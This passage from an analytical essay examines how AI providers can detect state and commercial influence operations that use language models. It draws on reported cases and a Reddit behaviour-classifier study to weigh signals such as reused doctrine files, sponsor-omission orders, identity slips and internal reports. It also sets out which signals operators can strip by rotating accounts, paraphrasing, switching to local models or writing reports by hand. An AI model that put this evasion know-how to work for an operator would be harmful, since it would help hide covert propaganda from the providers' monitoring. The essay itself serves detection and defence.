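Many legitimate businesses, including app makers and services that let developers choose between models, also pass customers' requests to AI models. Providers could require these businesses to know who their customers are and to attach the same code to all of a customer's requests, so that the provider sees the code but not the name. In the earlier example, the 200 suspicious requests would again be 80% of one customer's traffic, however many requests the reseller sent for others. The reseller could then remove that customer without affecting the rest.

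This is a good rule for resellers that could lose a contract by breaking it. It would improve detection and protect innocent customers, and the provider could ask for a name only when it had evidence of misuse. The reseller would still have to keep identity records secure, a serious burden for a small company. A dishonest reseller could also give an operator a new code every day, so providers would need to audit the codes.

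The rule would be much less effective against transfer stations, which exist to get around providers' restrictions. Qian found that each new control, from phone verification to biometric checks, had led to a new way of evading it. For *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng interviewed a woman who earned 16,000 rupiah, about a dollar, for opening an account and buying a subscription with a card that brokers supplied. She never learned who would use it. An identity check on the account would correctly identify her but reveal nothing about the user.

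Another Indonesian, a student, said that each job done by someone she recruited paid 50,000 rupiah, about $3, including her share. At that price, opening 29 accounts, as many as the Bangladeshi operator used, would cost less than $90 in labour. The operator would also pay for the subscriptions and the broker's profit, and some attempts would fail because a card did not work or the person failed a face check. The total would still be cheap for a firm that sells influence, though perhaps not for one person working alone.

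## Which signals remain when the tactics are combined

An operator who can buy accounts for a few dollars each can also keep batches small, use several models, invent a purpose for every request and reword the results. No publicly documented influence operation clearly did all of this at once. Most used one or two of the tactics, so any claim about which signals would remain if an operator combined them all is partly guesswork.

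A signal is robust if the operator can't remove it without losing something the operation needs, such as speed, consistency or pay, if it is uncommon in innocent use, and if the provider can observe it. Many signals fail at least one of these conditions. Money from a hidden sponsor is essential to a paid operation and rare among novelists, but the provider can't see the bank transfers. A request for 50 short posts is easy to see, but advertisers make such requests every day, and an operator can ask for five instead.

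How rare a signal is among innocent customers often matters more than how many operators show it. In a hypothetical example, the odds that a customer is an operator start at 1 to 10,000. If 40% of operators and 2% of innocent customers ask for large batches of posts, such a request multiplies the odds by 20, to 1 to 500. If 20% of operators but only 1 in 100,000 innocent customers ask for help with a report on their fake accounts, that request multiplies the odds by 20,000, to 2 to 1. But a provider that relied on such requests would miss the other 80% of operators, and the absence of one is weak evidence of innocence because it lowers the odds by only a fifth.

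### Wording, vocabulary and batch size

Operators can easily change these features. Smaller batches require more requests for the same number of posts, but a program can send them. Paraphrasing a post takes one more request and defeats exact output matching.

Vocabulary is also easy to change, at least for an organised operation. According to Anthropic, GTG-84006, the network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group, kept lists of banned words in files that its AI agent consulted. An operation that works this way can drop a telltale word from all its future posts by adding one entry to a list.

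Words that are themselves the message are harder to change. The same network replaced "Woman, Life, Freedom", the slogan of Iran's 2022 protests, with "Woman, Resistance, Freedom", a variant used by the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK). The operators could hardly promote the MEK without using its language. But the group's sincere supporters presumably also use the slogan, so it is a sign of political allegiance, not of a fake account.

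### Instructions that operators reuse

An operator who uses a model to write for many personas has to give it the campaign's aims, enemies and rules. Explaining these afresh every time is slow and leads to inconsistencies, so many operators write the instructions once and supply them in every session.

The clearest example is GTG-84002, the operation that Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. One person ran it, through an AI persona named "Deadshot" on a private platform. A master doctrine file gave Claude the same mission, to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, across hundreds of sessions. The work it guided was unusually varied:

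- about 300 fake influencer accounts on social media
- a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one and published human-rights reports
- testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council
- personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists
- dossiers on UN investigators who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan

Without a shared file, the operator would have had to keep five lines of work consistent from memory. The file also named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients, which made it far more incriminating than any post from the 300 accounts.

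Repetition alone would not have been suspicious, because most business software that uses a model sends the same standing instructions with every request. A provider therefore has to consider what the instructions are for. Deadshot's file stated a covert political aim. A file with only a list of topics and some style rules would have been much weaker evidence.

GTG-84002 used one account, so it can't show whether reused instructions remain a signal when an operation is split across accounts. GTG-84006 is a closer test because its participants shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination. Anthropic still linked them to the MEK and its political front, and found that at least four of them worked for the front's official media outlets. They all used an AI agent called "Viktor". Each participant's workspace had its own memory files, but the same playbook appeared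 in all of them. One participant loaded the MEK's founding doctrine into the agent's memory as "strategic base data" for the others to reuse.

Anthropic also found references to a contract, committee approval and the MEK's leadership, but has not said which clue first connected the accounts. The case is good evidence that a shared playbook can persist across separate accounts, but it does not show that the playbook alone is enough to find them.

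A shared playbook may also become less reliable as evidence of shared control. One operator in Anthropic's report was building a course to teach the workflow to others. If ten unrelated agencies took the course, their instructions might look alike. The provider could still treat the workflow as evidence of misuse, but it would be wrong to count the ten agencies as one operation.

### Orders to leave the sponsor out

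Several sets of instructions specified who or what to leave out. The testimony in GTG-84002 could not mention the UAE. GTG-84006's early Instagram posts left out the MEK's name to look like neutral news. In the China-linked campaign that OpenAI named Tech and Tariffs, users wanted cartoons that showed only Donald Trump, with no imagery of China or Xi Jinping.

This may be a fairly robust signal, because an operation that pretends to be independent can't easily mention its sponsor. Innocent customers also forbid certain subjects, but an advertiser seldom asks for an advertisement that omits the client. However, the rule about Xi has another possible explanation, since drawing cartoons of him is risky for anyone in China. An operator could also leave the rule out of the request and delete the sponsor's name by hand. These are three cases noticed after the fact, and no published test has measured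 how often innocent customers give similar instructions.

### Fixed formats and repeated sequences

An operator who publishes automatically needs answers that software can read. The French advertising agency's program relied on the same labelled fields every time, so changing the fields would have meant changing the program, which might take a competent programmer only an afternoon.

Fixed formats are also very common in honest software, so they are weak evidence of a new operation. They are much more useful for recognising an old one. If a banned operator's exact arrangement of fields appears on a new account, the provider has good reason to look further.

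The order of requests can be distinctive too. In an Iranian operation that OpenAI named Bogus Bylines, the operators invented seven journalists and placed articles about the war between the United States and Iran in real publications. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms*, they asked ChatGPT to check an English draft against a publication's submission rules, accepted its edits and then asked for an email pitching the article to the editor. They could repeat this sequence for every outlet. One article reached a Florida newspaper through PeaceVoice, a distributor of opinion pieces that the paper had worked with for years.

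A freelance journalist would make the same three requests in the same order. Making them under seven names is less common, though a public relations firm that places articles for clients might do it too. The sequence becomes suspicious mainly when the provider can show that the authors don't exist.

### Slips about identity and place

The three Iranian accounts in GTG-34001 belonged to people working within or for separate state propaganda institutions. They used VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but they named their locations, employers and roles in conversation, and some of their documents had an institution's branding in the footer. Anthropic confirmed several identities from public sources.

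Some of these disclosures were probably careless, but others were necessary for the work. One operator worked for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, part of Iran's culture ministry. The documents included a nine-part plan for influence abroad and arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral. An operator can't have a model prepare an official plan for a ministry without telling it something about the ministry. The operator could have used a false name and replaced it afterwards, but with long documents this is tedious and easy to get wrong.

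Accidental slips accumulate with time. If an operator has a 0.1% chance of revealing something in each conversation, the chance of at least one slip in 1,000 conversations is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Spreading the conversations evenly over 20 accounts leaves that total unchanged, but each account then has only about a 5% chance of containing a slip. A provider that finds a slip on one account also learns nothing about the other 19 unless it can link them. Account rotation therefore weakens this signal but doesn't remove it.

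An accidental mention of an employer identifies the user but doesn't show misuse, because someone else at the same Iranian ministry might only want help with a letter. In GTG-34001, the accounts also contained persona systems, lists of targets and plans for making state messages look like independent opinion. This material established the misuse.

Social media platforms can reveal where a persona's account is run from, even if the operator never mentions the location to a model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the X account of Bogus Bylines' "Ervin B. Hoskins", supposedly an American freelance writer, was connected through an Android app for West Asia. Rewording his articles would not remove this evidence. However, an operator with better control over phones and connections could avoid leaving it, and the account of a real American reporter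 living in Tehran would show the same kind of connection.

### Reports to managers and clients

The most revealing requests are often about running the operation itself. In the data centre campaign, which OpenAI named Data Center Bandwagon, the operators had ChatGPT write and polish work reports. One report described how to build believable Facebook personas around daily life, have the accounts interact with one another and combine ordinary posts with paid advertising. The operators were probably employed by a private company that seems to have worked for provincial governments, which would expect reports. The users in Tech and Tariffs also asked for help with work reports.

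Dark Clark, the Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI exposed in October 2026, used ChatGPT mainly for internal reporting. It is named after "Mia Clark", the invented head of a front organisation called the Social Research Center. In a passage quoted in Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*, OpenAI wrote that this was Dark Clark's main use of AI and that Bogus Bylines also used AI extensively for internal reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* has a section on internal reporting in both operations.

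A provider looking only for fake posts would have missed much of Dark Clark. Employees in Latin America, who apparently believed the centre was genuine, wrote most of its original material (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators' reports mentioned the centre and discussed its employees' pay, hiring and dismissal. OpenAI concluded from these details that the operators probably controlled the centre rather than just working for it or watching it, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian summary of the case.

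The reports were less reliable about results. CNA noted that the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, even if they had no part in them. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* added that Bogus Bylines' reports appeared to exaggerate its success through misleading calculations. People who have to justify their pay have a reason to exaggerate. A provider can therefore use a report as strong evidence that somebody is running fake accounts, but needs other evidence of what the accounts achieved.

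One of Dark Clark's more surprising claims had outside support. The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian outlet covered one such event. A Polish news report on the event led a far-right member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on people who support Bandera.

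Internal paperwork is a distinctive signal because few innocent customers describe managing their own fake accounts, but operators can keep it out of a monitored model without much effort. An operator who answers to a manager or client has to write reports, but could spend an extra hour typing them instead of using the model. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher quoted by WXXI News, said the operators were using AI as a shortcut, like everyone else, and that it "helped get them caught".

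### Coordination that anyone can see

Personas that support each other leave traces on social media no matter which model wrote their posts. While investigating Tech and Tariffs, OpenAI found another set of X accounts whose owners falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of those accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company could not have found them by searching its stored answers.

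OpenAI followed the accounts' interactions and found that they repeatedly amplified accounts from the Tech and Tariffs group. Members of both groups also quoted the same tweet by an unrelated person within a few hours. OpenAI checked every account that had quoted the tweet, and all of them looked fake, with few or no followers, few posts and creation dates in late 2025. It judged that both groups were probably part of one network. An account had also shared some of the same images of the Philippine president as the older Nine–emdash Line operation, but OpenAI considered this insufficient to establish a connection.

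New personas have no followers, so an operation whose accounts stop interacting loses a way to make them look popular. But accounts that quote the same tweet within hours aren't necessarily coordinated, because fans, activists and people who have just read the same news do this too. The provider also needs some known accounts to start from. OpenAI already knew which X accounts were posting its models' text, and could look for others connected to them.

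### How the signals compare

The table shows how each tactic affects each signal. An entry is "documented" if a publicly reported operation used the tactic and the effect was visible, "experimental" if a test measured the effect, and "inferred" if it is based only on reasoning.

| Signal | Many accounts and small batches | Several providers or local models | Cover stories | Rewriting | Mixing with ordinary traffic |
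|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Lost, inferred | Weaker, inferred | Weaker, inferred | Remains, documented | Weaker, inferred |
| Wording of posts | Remains, documented | Weaker, inferred | Remains, inferred | Weaker, experimental | Remains, inferred |
| Similar subjects across accounts | Weaker, experimental | Weaker, inferred | Weaker, inferred | Remains, inferred | Weaker, inferred |
| Fixed output format | Remains, documented | Weaker, inferred | Weaker, inferred | Remains, documented | Weaker, documented |
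| Reused instructions | Remains, documented | Weaker, inferred | Remains, inferred | Remains, documented | Weaker, documented |
| Slips about identity and place | Weaker, inferred | Weaker, inferred | Remains, inferred | Remains, documented | Remains, documented |
| Internal paperwork | Remains, documented | Remains, documented | Remains, documented | Remains, documented | Remains, documented |
| Coordination in public | Remains, documented | Remains, documented | Remains, inferred | Remains, documented | Remains, inferred |

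Half of the 40 entries are inferences, and many of the documented ones rest on a single operation, in several cases the Kenyan operator's. That operator's batches of 50 were still visible while Claude was humanising the drafts, but the same template also appeared in work for retail brands, which made it weaker evidence of political work. The experimental result on similar subjects comes from embedding-based linking, which could link accounts that shared a narrow subject but almost never linked general ones.

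Six of the eight entries for the use of several providers or local models are inferences, because one company's records don't cover what happened elsewhere. If an operator divides the writing between two providers, each receives the instructions and can still recognise them. If the operator moves all the writing to a local model, no provider receives the instructions.

Paperwork is the most persistent signal in the table partly because none of the five tactics is designed to hide it. Its unbroken row describes operators who disguised their posts but used a monitored model to write reports about them. The row would look very different if they wrote the reports themselves.

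### A test of behaviour on Reddit

There is better experimental evidence that behaviour can reveal operators when their text does not, but it comes from social media, not requests to a model. Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, studied more than 38 million steps of activity by 12,064 Reddit users active between 2015 and 2018. Reddit had linked 99 of these users to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind Jenna Abrams.

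The researchers treated each account's history as a series of situations and choices. A situation records, for example, what response the account has recently received, and a choice might be to start a thread, comment on one or reply to someone. In the simplest version, the account's "policy" is a table of proportions:

π(action | situation) = times the account chose the action in that situation / times it was in that situation

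A classifier then learned to distinguish the Russian accounts' policies from everyone else's, without reading a word they wrote. A competing classifier used embeddings of the text. The scores below are macro-F1, which balances missed accounts against false alarms and gives Russian and ordinary accounts equal weight:

| Actions observed per account | Behaviour (simplest version) | Text |
|---|---|---|
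| 3 | 91.4% | 74.2% |
| 50 | 94.4% | 89.7% |
| Full history | 93.9% | 91.2% |

A more complex version, which trained a model to imitate each account, scored 94.9% on full histories. Behaviour was only slightly better than text on full histories, but its advantage was larger on very short ones, which is encouraging for catching operators who rotate their accounts.

Even a detector that scores 94.9% would produce many false alarms if operators are a tiny share of a model's customers, as they probably are. If the test included all 12,064 users and errors were evenly divided, the detector caught about 89 of the 99 Russian accounts and wrongly flagged about ten others, a false-positive rate of 0.08%. With one operator in 10,000 accounts, about one flag in ten would be correct. That is much better than the single-request detector with its 1% false-positive rate, but still far too low to justify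 automatic bans.

When Schneider and colleagues replaced 40% of actions with random ones, the simplest version of the method still scored 90.9%. But an operator trying to evade detection would copy ordinary users rather than act randomly. Of the 99 Russian accounts, 50 mostly started threads, 31 mostly posted top-level comments, and the other 18 already behaved more like ordinary users. Even so, starting threads made up 34.4% of those 18 accounts' actions, compared with 4.9% for ordinary users.

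The Russian accounts also differed from ordinary users in their timing. They acted again within a minute 25.2% of the time, about twice as often as ordinary users, and were more likely to go more than three days without acting. Their activity peaked between 12:00 and 14:00 UTC, which the researchers interpret as an attempt to reach Americans early in the morning. It was also mid-afternoon in St Petersburg, so the accounts may have been busiest then because the staff were at work.

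Operators who use language models may not show these habits. The Russian accounts rarely replied to anybody, perhaps because conversation takes more labour than starting a thread. The influence-as-a-service operator had Claude decide how to respond to individual posts and write the replies, so conversation takes little labour. The sample is also narrow, since all 99 accounts came from one organisation and Reddit had already identified them.

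A provider could build something similar from sequences of requests, such as a biography followed by ten opinions and a report. It is unknown whether operators' first few requests are as distinctive as the Russian accounts' first few actions on Reddit. Many of those accounts began by starting several threads in quick succession, which new users tend to avoid, but it is not unusual for a new customer to ask a model for a biography.

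### What the operators who got caught can't tell us

The most serious objection to calling any of these signals robust is that every documented entry in the table comes from an operation that somebody found. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that OpenAI says it has disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since early 2024, though not all were influence operations. Nobody knows how many it missed. Signals that depend on carelessness may therefore look more common than they are, because operators who never discuss their employer or upload a doctrine file may be missing from the evidence.

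Operations that outsiders found first are a partial check, because the provider did not find them through the signals it favours. Researchers led Anthropic to the Central African operation, where it found reused templates, standing instructions and staff paperwork. Meta led OpenAI to No Bell, the operation with the fictitious Dr Godsin, where OpenAI found Russian-language instructions from a manager. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operator, who used the same template repeatedly, but this example is less independent because another provider had already noticed the operator.

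In all three cases, the operators left at least one of the traces in the table. That is mildly reassuring, but three is a very small sample. Companies are also less likely to publish a case in which they followed a tip and found nothing suspicious.

A better estimate of the missing cases would require two lists of operations compiled independently, for example one by an AI company and one by a social media platform. If the lists contained 40 and 30 operations and had 6 in common, a standard method borrowed from wildlife surveys would estimate the total as:

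40 × 30 / 6 = 200

The estimate would be too low if careful operators were hard for both companies to find, as they probably are. Tips between the companies would also distort it, because an operation that only one of them had discovered would appear on both lists. Even so, a rough lower limit would be more useful than a count of successes, and companies could calculate one without publishing their customers' names.

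### Whether operators abandon signals after publication

The history of internal paperwork offers some evidence of how quickly operators who read threat reports stop producing a signal once it has been published. Sneer Review's performance review became public in June 2025. At the same time, KIOS reported that another China-linked operation had used ChatGPT to write apparent marketing material advertising fake social media campaigns and the recruitment of intelligence sources.

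The habit persisted after that publicity, so the signal still had some use for at least 16 months after it was published. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) covered the Chinese law enforcement user who asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. Further examples came from Data Center Bandwagon and Tech and Tariffs in June, and from Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines in October.

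However, these were different operators in at least three countries, and some may never have read about the earlier cases. Any who had read about them and started writing their own reports would no longer appear in the record. The cases show that some operators are still careless, which is useful to a provider, but they don't show that any particular operator would be slow to learn.

Providers can slow operators' learning by publishing less detail. For example, they could report that an operation reused its instructions but share the exact instructions only with other companies. Outside researchers would then have less evidence to check the providers' conclusions.

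### Whether many personas require coordination

Some traces come from the work itself, so even careful operators have trouble avoiding them. Somebody has to decide what each persona will say, keep its story consistent and make it act at the right time. A network of 300 accounts that each post twice a day needs 18,000 posts a month. If a person spent one minute writing fresh instructions for each post, that would take 300 hours, or nearly two full-time jobs. Reusing instructions saves most of that labour. Software can reword them automatically, but it still has to preserve their aims.

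The published cases support this reply fairly well for large operations. The UAE-linked operator had a doctrine file, the MEK-aligned network had a common playbook and an approval committee, and the Chinese clusters had written procedures for their accounts. These operations differed in country, politics and organisation, but all needed a way to keep the work consistent.

The reply is weaker on whether a provider can observe the coordination. Anthropic concluded from the templates in the Central African case that most of the planning happened before anyone prompted Claude. It also found that central instruction files let people produce content without coordinating with, or even knowing, one another. A provider that looks for messages between colleagues may therefore find none and might see only the instruction file. If the operators run a model locally, the provider would not see the file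 either.

Small operations also need much less coordination, and they are not always less effective. Bogus Bylines had seven fictitious authors and placed almost 100 articles, some on the American site Daily Kos and the British site Middle East Monitor. OpenAI rated it Category 4 on the Breakout Scale. The Malaysian platform, with about a thousand fake accounts, reached only Category 2, and Tech and Tariffs reached Category 1. The Iranian operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little engagement. OpenAI found that campaigns to place stories in established media appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts, WXXI News reported.

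One person could plausibly keep seven biographies in a notebook and write separate instructions for each article. An operator who did this and also wrote the reports by hand would avoid most of the request-side signals in the table. The operator would still have to submit the articles to real editors under false names, and an editor who asked for a video call or a former employer's phone number might discover more than the AI provider could.
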